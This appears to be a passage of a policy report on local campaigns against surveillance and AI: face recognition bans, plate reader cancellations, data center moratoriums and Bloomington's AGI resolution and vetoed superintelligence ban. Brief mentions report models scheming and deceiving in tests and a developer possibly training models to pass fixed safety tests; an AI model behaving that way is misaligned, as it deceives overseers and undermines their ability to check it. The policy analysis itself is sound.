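Machado extended the comparison to Latin America by studying documents from seven civil society organizations, along with press reports. The study's table lists no opposition to face recognition in five of its nine countries. Governments there could present the technology as an answer to chronic violent crime. Campaigners worried more about corrupt purchasing, weak data protection laws and fragile democracies, and they spent more effort on basic digital education. They still had successes, including a 2022 ruling by an Argentine court that face recognition on Buenos Aires public transport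 was unconstitutional. The study depends on public documents and leaves out informal activism, so opponents in those five countries may only have published little.

### Does oversight help a ban to pass?

San Francisco's supervisors argued over the burdens of their oversight law rather than the ban it contained, which suggests that a ban passes more easily as part of a larger bill.

Several other campaigns went the opposite way and put a ban ahead of oversight rules. Somerville's ban began as an addendum to a draft oversight policy, according to SouthGATV's *Beyond San Francisco, more cities are saying no to facial recognition*, but the council passed the ban first and by itself. Minneapolis campaigners set aside their oversight ordinance and won a ban 13–0, and New Orleans's sponsors dropped most of their oversight rules before the vote. In Virginia, Lashrecse Aird originally proposed only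 that police get local government approval to use facial recognition. She told Vice that she found more support in the Senate for an outright ban.

A likely reason is that a ban on a tool the police don't own changes little for them, while an oversight law creates work for every department. Oversight is also the usual compromise. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at Berkeley, told the ABA Journal that the face recognition measures were the first time she had seen communities pause a surveillance technology. Until then, they had nearly always adopted the new tool and promised to supervise it.

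Oversight can still help campaigners later, as San Diego's yearly vote did, but it depends on the staff who apply it. Seattle passed an oversight ordinance in 2017. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the responsible employees there did not consider any of their surveillance tools algorithmic, although several used machine learning. Staff who overlook the software in their existing cameras may also miss an update that adds face recognition.

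### Three waves

All three of the larger waves began in a few places and spread, which fits the claim that early adopters make later ones more likely. The waves were very different in speed and shape.

| | Face recognition bans | Plate reader cancellations | Data center restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | May 2019 | 2025, after a few earlier cases | 2023, but mostly 2026 |
| Fastest period | 9 in seven months of 2020 | About 90 in September 2026 | Hundreds in 2026, by the higher counts |
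| Total | 22 by 2023 | 284 by 22 October 2026 | 54 to 632, depending on the count |
| Who had to act | A council majority | Often one sheriff, mayor or police chief | A council, county board or the voters |
| Politics | Mostly liberal cities | Both parties | Both parties |
| Latest direction | Nearly stopped in 2021 | About 30 in the first three weeks of October | Still spreading in November |

Imitation best fits the spread of face recognition bans. Nobody had measured what San Francisco's ban did to crime or wrongful arrests, so other councils couldn't learn much from its results, but they could copy its text. In Shipan and Volden's data on smoking restrictions, the effect of imitation faded within a couple of years, and new face recognition bans nearly stopped after about as long. The ACLU may also have run out of friendly councils. Most of the existing laws stayed in place. The Security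 Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 23 local governments with face recognition laws, two more than the association's May 2024 count.

With plate readers, officials learned from other places' bad experiences. The police chief in Menasha, Wisconsin, told the council that Flock's conduct in other municipalities had "greatly diminished my trust in the company". Five other Wisconsin agencies jointly announced that they were leaving Flock after learning that outsiders had received their data. Cancellations also made the network less useful to those who stayed, as Richmond, Virginia, found. Smoking laws didn't have this effect.

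The list grew from 137 places on 28 August to 284 eight weeks later. State coercion explains only a small part of that growth, since about 11 of the roughly 150 entries for August and September cite state action in Florida or Texas. Councils reacting separately to the same event may explain more. If two councils both cancelled because of The Washington Post's report on stalking by officers, for example, the policy did not spread from one to the other.

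Competition between local governments seems to encourage data center pauses rather than deter them, because one town's pause gives its neighbours a reason to pause too. County boards make many of these decisions, and *EJAI* (2026) gives Orange and Durham counties in North Carolina as examples.

Residents' own complaints also matter. *Beyond PUE* (Sultana and Ahmed, 2026) reports that the board of Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a year-long moratorium in April 2026 in response to concerns about energy and water. It also cites an estimate that local opposition helped delay or cancel $156 billion of projects in 2025, before most of the moratoriums existed. That figure covers any project where opposition played a part, so it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's finding that moratoriums were delaying only three projects.

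### Why organizations abandon algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), the broadest study of such campaigns, covers more than local government. It examined 40 systems that people had tried to stop, including chatbots, welfare software and predictive policing. Owners had abandoned 24 of them, at least in some places. The researchers built a timeline of each case from news reports, court papers and other public records, then looked for common patterns.

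Researchers found six phases in such campaigns: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In Pittsburgh, for example, the city had tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students then used a records request to show that officials had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods involved. The phases can repeat or occur out of order, and the researchers warn campaigners not to treat them as instructions.

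Several of the seven factors that Johnson and colleagues identified fit the local campaigns well. Owners gave up stand-alone tools more easily than ones that other work depended on, which may help explain Detroit. They also responded faster once the press was paying attention. Oregon's human services department, for example, halted a four-year pilot of child welfare software two weeks after an Associated Press story. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. Court cases took years, and Medicaid recipients in Idaho needed 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to win a settlement.

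The researchers conclude that passing new bans takes far less time than applying old laws in court. But a ban on a private product can end up in court anyway, as with RealPage's lawsuits. All the new policies the researchers found for their cases restricted the use of a system, not its development.

The study describes how systems ended better than it explains why. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favours campaigns that attracted the press, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They also suspect that some organizations had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial projections.

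### How opponents fought back

Of opponents' six main tactics, amending a bill worked most reliably, because it required only a clause or two. Officials in six of the 17 cities The Markup examined said loopholes let police receive face recognition results from others. In Pittsburgh, council member Ricky Burgess voted for the ban but complained that it exempted software that other police departments shared.

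California's pause on face recognition with police body cameras ended because state senators had added an expiry date, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Even when a ban has no loopholes, people may disagree about what it allows. Northampton's police chief said the department could use results from outside sources, although an ACLU lawyer said the law had no exceptions.

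Attempts to replace bans with weaker laws had mixed results. The tactic succeeded in Virginia, where software companies had little input into the 2021 ban but sent lobbyists the next year. Aird told reporters that the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association called the replacement "the nation's most stringent set of rules". Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, criticized its accuracy standard, comparing it to tackling police brutality by "checking the gun isn't racist". Anchorage's assembly rejected a similar rewrite, and Washington State's weaker law didn't prevent King County's ban.

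In many state legislatures, the industry didn't need a substitute because the bills died. Nearly all of those bills would have left private companies free to use face recognition, according to SDM, so the vendors were protecting their sales to government.

In 2022, rising crime was an effective argument for reversing a ban. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two, and police said they needed every possible tool. Vermont had already loosened its near-total ban to allow investigations of child sex crimes. The same arguments could also keep a ban from passing. In West Lafayette, Indiana, a proposed ban failed twice in six months, and its sponsor, David Sanders, blamed worries about police morale. In 2026, the crime argument was much less effective in defending plate readers, even in Tempe.

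Suing worked only against laws that bind private companies, such as the limits on rent-setting software in Berkeley and New York State.

Preemption has done little against these measures so far, but the smoking data suggest it would be the most powerful tactic if it succeeded.

Renaming or replacing a product gets around a campaign most easily when the campaign targets a company. PredPol, a predictive policing firm, became Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its software, Johnson and colleagues report. It also replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with one about community policing. In 2023 another police technology company bought some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software going. Denver similarly replaced Flock with Axon. A new name doesn't help a vendor where a city has banned what the product does, though police may still argue,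 as San Diego's did about Flock's Nova platform, that the product falls outside the rules.

### What would improve the evidence

The evidence on why campaigns win is weak. Several things usually changed at once, as in San Diego, and officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Journalists also report victories more often than proposals that never reached a vote.

Nobody appears to have published a quantitative study of which cities adopt face recognition bans. The nearest model is *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (2018), which examined how well the characteristics of the first states to adopt a policy predict whether it becomes federal law. These characteristics included wealth, ideology and the share of people living in cities. Researchers could do a similar study of cities by following all those above a certain size, year by year, as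 Shipan and Volden did with smoking restrictions. They would need to record crime rates, existing contracts, council membership, the number of groups involved and whether a neighbouring city had acted. Companies that count data center moratoriums by searching council records have shown that failed proposals can also be found.

Researchers could separate the effect of a scandal from that of local organizing by comparing cities whose plate reader contracts expired just before The Washington Post's August 2026 report with cities whose contracts expired just after it. Cities signed these contracts at different times, so whether one came up for renewal in June or September was largely chance. The comparison would miss many cases, because nearly three-quarters of the cancellations that the Institute for Justice lists from August to October ended contracts early. That share also suggests that campaigners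 may not need to wait for a renewal date.

Coalition breadth is harder to study, because groups tend to join campaigns that already look winnable. A national organization could avoid this problem by listing twenty similar towns, choosing ten at random and sending organizers there first. It probably couldn't help all twenty at once anyway.

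## Campaigns over frontier AI: what has been tried and what carries over

On 10 June 2026 the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 9–0 to ask Congress for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), described in its resolution as AI that would match and then surpass people at every kind of thinking. Councils in the earlier campaigns had acted on cameras, contracts, landlords or building sites within their own borders. Bloomington had no AGI to restrict, so its campaign is a good test of what local organizing can do about a technology that companies build elsewhere.

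### Bloomington's resolution

In 2023, council member Dave Rollo proposed a moratorium on general AI until its "alignment with human values and well-being is guaranteed". He withdrew the proposal after an hour of debate, once Indiana University had weighed in (The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*). In 2026 he told colleagues that he had contacted the university's Luddy School, where researchers work on AI safety (Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards*). The council adopted the 2026 resolution with no votes against.

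Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out its argument in 18 opening clauses. Some state that leading companies are competing to build AGI, which may arrive within a few years, and that AI will soon write all its own code, so a system could keep improving itself without human guidance. They also state that methods for keeping AI in line with human values are falling behind, that developers don't understand how their own models work, and that models have schemed and deceived people in tests. The rest cite warnings from well-known figures, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 25%.

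None of the 18 clauses mentions an effect on Bloomington. Most of Seattle's data center ordinance describes local effects, because the city needed them to justify a zoning law. Bloomington didn't need them because its resolution doesn't bind any company or official outside city hall. It urges elected officials to learn about the risks and invites other local governments to help raise awareness. It also asks federal representatives to investigate, to work on international agreements and to restrict AGI development "unless AGI safety is guaranteed". Its only order is for the city clerk to send copies to state and federal officials.

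A moratorium that required a guarantee that an AGI could never cause extinction would in effect be a ban by Congress. Nobody has proposed a test that could prove this, and engineers can't guarantee even that a bridge will never fall.

### What Anthropic had asked for

The resolution's last clause overstates the position of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by saying it had called for a global pause on developing the most powerful AI systems. In a 4 June post called "When AI Builds Itself", the company said the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It wanted developers to agree on a coordinated, verifiable way to do so if systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks (Arab News, *Anthropic says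 AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, 2026). It also said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026).

So Anthropic favored preparing for a pause and had some sympathy for using one, but in June it did not ask anyone to stop. The council's mistake came from the press. Its resolution cites an AFP story whose headline announced a call for a pause, and *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) made the same claim later in its headline.

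The resolution also wrongly states that AI's training capabilities grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 3.43 months. Its source is a 2018 post about the computing power used in training, which isn't the same as ability, and at that rate 300,000-fold growth takes about five years, not seven. This error is harmless, but the one about Anthropic could hurt. The claim that a leading developer wants to stop is the best argument in the resolution for persuading a sceptical legislator, and it can be refuted with the company's own words.

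### From a resolution to a vetoed ban

On 4 November the council went further, voting 7–0 with two members absent to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying artificial superintelligence within city limits. Rollo defined superintelligence as an autonomous system that outperforms people in virtually all cognitive fields and improves itself without continuous human supervision. *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (WBIW, 2026) reports that the city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, and describes the measure as a stopgap in the absence of state and federal law. *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) reports that the ban drew mockery and that its supporters mainly hoped to prompt other governments to act.

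Mayor Kerry Thomson, who had signed the June resolution, refused to sign the ban. In her statement of 19 November, printed in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had over them. She also worried that the ban would discourage researchers and investors. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that Rollo had already responded to the worry about researchers at a council meeting the evening before her statement, saying that his ordinance targeted something "emphatically not what tech businesses are using here or at IU". The council could override her with six votes at its 2 December meeting, but Rollo said he hoped to work with her on a version she would sign.

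Thomson's strongest objection was that enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity, just after it had strengthened protections against government surveillance. Bloomington had spent much of 2026 removing its license plate readers, and its council took similar steps in both campaigns.

| | Plate readers | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | March, unanimous: more oversight of the city's Flock cameras | June, 9–0: federal moratorium on AGI |
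| Immediate effect | In April the police chief said the readers would be gone within days | Clerk sends copies to officials |
| Public comment | At least 29 speakers on the October ban | "A few" speakers on the June resolution |
| Ban | October, 7–0 | November, 7–0, then vetoed |

The plate reader dates come from *Bloomington City Council passes Flock limits resolution, delays considering housing ordinance* (Indiana Daily Student, 2026), *‘Where does it stop?’* (Indiana Daily Student, 2026), and *Bloomington council votes 7–0 to ban license plate readers* (Askins, 2026). The same council took both sets of votes within nine months, so differences between cities can't explain the different results. The police could act on a mere resolution because they controlled the cameras. Nobody in Bloomington controlled a superintelligent system, and the council could enforce a ban only by monitoring what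 private individuals ran on their computers.

No other American city appears to have copied either of Bloomington's measures. Indiana's legislature might also step in if the city tried to enforce the ban. In 2016, a state bill halted Bloomington's proposed plastic bag ban, according to the law review note *State Legislative Preemption in Indiana* (2018).

### Laws in California and New York

A speaker at the June meeting told Bloomington's council that AI companies and their lobbyists had blocked "any meaningful regulation of AI" (CATS TV's *CATSweek* (2026)). By then California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, although the companies had helped weaken them.

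| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if it poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
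| Largest fine | A share of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Fate | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with changes; in force from January 2027 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill might give the public a false sense of security because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky. That was a reasonable criticism of the threshold but a weaker one of the bill's purpose, since the most expensive models tend to be the ones whose abilities surprise people.

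SB 53, from the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, dropped the rule against releasing dangerous models. New York's legislature had included a similar rule in the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $30 million, but Hochul's changes removed the rule. Both enacted laws require companies to publish their policies and report what goes wrong. They resemble a surveillance oversight ordinance without the council vote, because no public body decides whether companies may proceed.

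SB 53 also overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but the city that started the wave of face recognition bans can't pass such a rule for them.

### Preemption, money and a federal ban

In 2025, Congress came close to suspending state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. Its opponents included Republican governors, dozens of state attorneys general from both parties, child safety groups, and musicians who wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices. Few of them were thinking about human extinction, but if the moratorium had survived, California could hardly have begun enforcing SB 53 three months after passing it.

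President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and asked for a draft federal law to override them. The order said the draft should exempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions cover most of the powers that local campaigns rely on, but not frontier safety laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. Congress appears not to have passed such a law by early December.

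Both sides also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor a single, light national standard. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports safety rules. By comparison, Amazon reportedly spent $24,000 lobbying Portland's council over face recognition, about one five-thousandth of what Leading the Future raised in a year. National election funding and lobbying in one city are different kinds of spending, but the gap gives an idea of how much opponents think is at stake.

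In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A federal department could at least employ people to answer the questions that Bloomington's mayor asked. The bill probably had no chance in a Congress whose Republican leaders wanted fewer AI rules, so for now it mainly gives campaigners something specific to ask candidates about.

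### PauseAI and its local groups

PauseAI is the closest thing to a grassroots movement on frontier AI. Joep Meindertsma, who co-wrote an article that Bloomington's resolution cites, founded it in the Netherlands in 2023. Its volunteers have formed local groups in many countries that protest, hand out leaflets and meet legislators. They want an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe. The groups recruit locally but mostly lobby national politicians, because city councils can't sign treaties.

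The British branch drew more attention in 2025 with a narrower complaint. Google had released a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before publishing a full report on its safety tests. PauseAI protested outside the London office of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. The company said it was meeting its commitments. Parliamentarians who would hesitate to endorse a global halt could still support this narrower demand.

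### Model bills and the path from city to state

Legal text spreads as easily for frontier AI as it did for face recognition. Hochul's version of the RAISE Act borrowed heavily from California's SB 53, which let her claim that companies wouldn't face conflicting rules. But California had weakened its frontier AI law before New York copied it, whereas other cities modeled their face recognition bans on San Francisco's full-strength ban.

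A template for city bans is much harder to write for frontier AI than for face recognition. San Francisco's one-sentence ban worked because each department could find out whether it was using face recognition. Under Bloomington's ordinance, someone would have to decide whether a system outperformed people in virtually all fields. The state laws avoid that problem by setting a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, but cities, unlike developers, don't know how many operations a system's training used.

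The Massachusetts campaigners won city bans and then used them to lobby for a state law. For frontier AI the order has mostly been reversed. States acted before any city did, and cities in California can no longer do so. Cities elsewhere can still pass resolutions to get legislators' attention, a tactic that has had some success before. In 1982 more than 150 Vermont towns voted at their annual meetings for a freeze on nuclear weapons, campaigners put the question on ballots around the country that autumn, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution. No freeze followed, though historians still argue over whether the movement pushed Ronald Reagan towards arms control. The Vermont votes got attention because so many towns held them in the same month. A resolution from one college town is easier to ignore, so campaigners who want to use resolutions should probably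 prepare thirty and introduce them together.

### Unlikely allies

This tactic carries over best to frontier AI. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatories included Hinton; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. That November, Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who later ordered license plate readers off state highways, also spoke against a second attempt at federal preemption.

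Such alliances have been better at stopping things than at getting new laws passed. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA both supported SB 1047, but a Democratic governor vetoed it. The 99–1 vote, by contrast, only required each ally to want some state law to survive, not to agree on which one. The campaign against Flock followed the same pattern: it won contract cancellations quickly but legislation slowly.

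### Renewal dates and records requests

Cities buy frontier AI as office software. In 2025 San Francisco offered Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, to about 30,000 city workers. Campaigners could oppose such contracts when they come up for renewal. But cities account for a tiny share of AI companies' revenue, whereas police departments and other public agencies are Flock's main customers. Each city that left Flock's network also made the cameras less useful to its neighbours, but Copilot would work equally well for Oakland if San Francisco cancelled.

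A city could still choose to buy AI only from companies that publish their safety tests, admit outside evaluators and protect employees who report dangers. One city's policy would change nothing, but the same clause in the contracts of several large states might. Campaigners could supply the wording, as the ACLU did for license plate reader contracts. Because the executive order exempts what states buy, these conditions are safer from preemption than direct regulation.

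Records requests carry over poorly to frontier AI, because public records laws apply to governments and AI companies are private. Even city contracts can be hard to obtain. A Bloomington resident who asked for the Flock contract at first got heavily redacted copies. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it exempts those reports from the state's public records law. The public will get only an anonymized annual summary.

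Campaigners will therefore depend on insiders, journalists and the companies' own publications. The state laws help by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks, which outsiders can compare with the companies' conduct, as PauseAI did with Google's promise. Secret use of surveillance tools embarrassed officials in New Orleans and San Diego because those officials were responsible for the police. Evidence that a company broke its published policy could similarly embarrass a regulator.

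Data centers are the exception because developers need permits, power and water from public bodies, which keep records. Those bodies sometimes sign nondisclosure agreements that hide the customer's name, but Washington's governor has proposed barring developers from requiring such agreements. A ban would let campaigners find out which AI company a building is for, and they could argue for it without a new theory of AI risk.

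### Named victims

Campaigners can't name a victim of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but this matters less than they tend to fear, because few of the councils that restricted surveillance had a local victim either. People in those places could easily picture the harm, though, because they had seen what a police database or a stalker could do. Supporters of the Bloomington resolution had to rely on staged tests and expert opinion. A few people spoke for or against it, compared with at least 29 on the plate reader ban.

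In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had cut short its safety testing to release a model ahead of a rival. If they can prove that, the case will document the behavior that people worried about catastrophe fear most, and a family will be able to describe the harm. It would still be evidence of corporate haste, not of extinction risk, and campaigners who blur the two will have the same problem as the face recognition campaigners who cited error rates for guessing gender alongside wrongful arrests. A defendant could also fix the particular fault by adding controls for teenagers and keep racing its rivals.

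### Moratoriums that shift the burden of proof

Jo Ann Hardesty told Portland's council to "do the ban first", so that vendors would have to satisfy the city before they could sell. Most proposals to pause frontier AI use the same reasoning. The condition for ending the pause is crucial. Bloomington asked for a guarantee, and the Future of Life Institute asked for broad scientific consensus and strong public support. A guarantee is impossible, so opponents can fairly call a pause with that condition a ban. Whether the Institute's condition is met depends on who counts as a scientist and who measures the consensus.

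Measurable conditions are easier to defend in a legislature, but meeting them may not solve the problem. Virginia ended its ban on police face recognition by adopting an accuracy standard that leading software already passed. An AI developer could likewise train a model to pass a fixed set of safety tests. An independent body could reduce this risk by choosing the tests after the developer has finished the model and continuing to change them.

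Delay also affects different people in each case. While Portland wrote its rules, a few shops went without a camera system, and no other city gained an advantage by buying one. If the United States paused frontier training alone, its companies would argue that Chinese companies were catching up. Anthropic's warning about rivals racing ahead applies to countries too. Supporters of a pause answer that nobody wins a race to build something nobody can control. That argument is good if such systems can't be controlled, but much weaker if the leading developer could use its head start to make its systems safe. Disagreement over which is true explains much of the split between people who want a pause now and people who, like Anthropic, want the means to pause later.

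### What a city can't do

Developers can move, as xAI did when it built across the state line from Memphis. States can partly counter this. California's SB 53 applies to large frontier developers wherever they train their models, and few companies would give up the state's customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. Cities lack that leverage. If Bloomington banned a chatbot, its residents could still use it from the next town or through a VPN, and the company would lose almost nothing.

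A city that restricted private companies might also face lawsuits it could not afford, as Berkeley did when RealPage sued on free speech grounds over the city's restrictions on rent-setting software. A ban on deploying a model would probably bring a similar challenge from companies with far more money than RealPage, because a chatbot's answers are closer to ordinary speech than a suggested rent is.

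Enforcement also requires people who can tell whether a company is complying. San Diego ran its surveillance law without professional privacy staff, and Portland admitted that it couldn't test face recognition products. New York's law sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers, but even states compete for technical staff with companies that pay several times as much.

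An international pause would also need inspectors. Frontier AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure complicates monitoring a slowdown, according to a picture caption in Scientific American. In one respect that dependence makes monitoring easier, because a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. It is harder to find out which of the chips inside are training a new model and which are answering customers' questions. No local official has the access or the legal authority to check.

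### Data center moratoriums as a brake on frontier AI

Some people who fear frontier AI see data center moratoriums as the only practical way they can restrict it, because training needs enormous buildings and cities can refuse to allow them. Voters backed restrictions in 46 of 47 local measures in 2026. A zoning board can also reject a data center without having to define superintelligence. Each gigawatt that companies build a year later gives safety researchers a little more time and legislators another session.

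Critics first object that the effect is small. SemiAnalysis estimated that moratoriums were delaying capacity equal to about 6% of what would open in 2027. A shortage of that size might not slow frontier training, because a company that expects its next model to be its most valuable product could raise prices or limit free users before cutting back on training. Local rules based on floor area or megawatts would then mainly affect hospitals, shops and people who use AI for homework. Some projects would move to the Gulf or to states with cheaper land, where American safety campaigners have even less influence.

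The disagreement is about what limits AI companies' growth. If chips or electricity are scarcer than permitted sites, a moratorium delays projects that were already waiting for something else. If pauses spread through most of the places with spare power and sites become scarcer, the delays would add up. The 2026 wave spread quickly enough that this can't be ruled out, but the evidence so far favors the critics.

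A moratorium could still work as a bargaining chip. The national pause that Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed would end when Congress passed AI legislation, so companies that wanted to build would have a reason to accept safety rules. Local pauses don't give companies that reason, because councils write them to end when a study of water or zoning is finished. A town would struggle to make a building permit depend on federal AI law, and a court might well strike down such a condition.

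Campaigners who join these fights for reasons they don't disclose also take a risk. Once a developer has dealt with the power and water problems named in a local ordinance, a safety group that keeps objecting will look as if it never cared about those problems. Groups that say openly that they also worry about AI will lose a few allies early but avoid that accusation.

### Joining campaigns about present harms

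The two camps have long distrusted each other. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in a 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and three colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing to workers, artists and people whom algorithms misjudge. Many activists still suspect that talk of extinction flatters the companies by making their products sound all-powerful. The best evidence on whether concern about one kind of harm displaces concern about the other comes from Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophes without lowering concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. But the experiments measured only attitudes, and campaigners also compete for money and legislators'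 time.

Safety groups have a practical reason to join present-harm campaigns, which already have members. Seattle's campaign could mobilize people quickly because its organizers already had mailing lists, and groups that worry only about extinction have nothing comparable in most cities. These coalitions also protect laws that safety groups care about, as they did in the defeat of the federal moratorium. Several demands serve both causes, including whistleblower protection, independent testing and public incident reports.

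The case against safety groups joining local coalitions is partly political. The Seattle coalition grew out of the Democratic Socialists, climate groups and unions, and a safety group known as their partner may find Republican offices less welcoming when it needs votes for a treaty or a federal law. Some goals also conflict. A person who fears loss of control may be glad to see AI used widely in medicine and offices, while a union may want to keep it out. Passing one law can also make a legislature less willing to pass another, since legislators who have just passed a law on chatbots for children can tell voters they have dealt with AI.

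In the plate reader campaigns, unlikely allies got contracts cancelled but made slower progress on legislation. This suggests that safety groups would benefit from joining broad coalitions whenever they want to stop something, such as a preemption bill, a gag on employees or a secret deal with a developer. To write rules for frontier models, they need a smaller group that agrees on what the rules are for, because many opponents of AI might be satisfied with parental controls.
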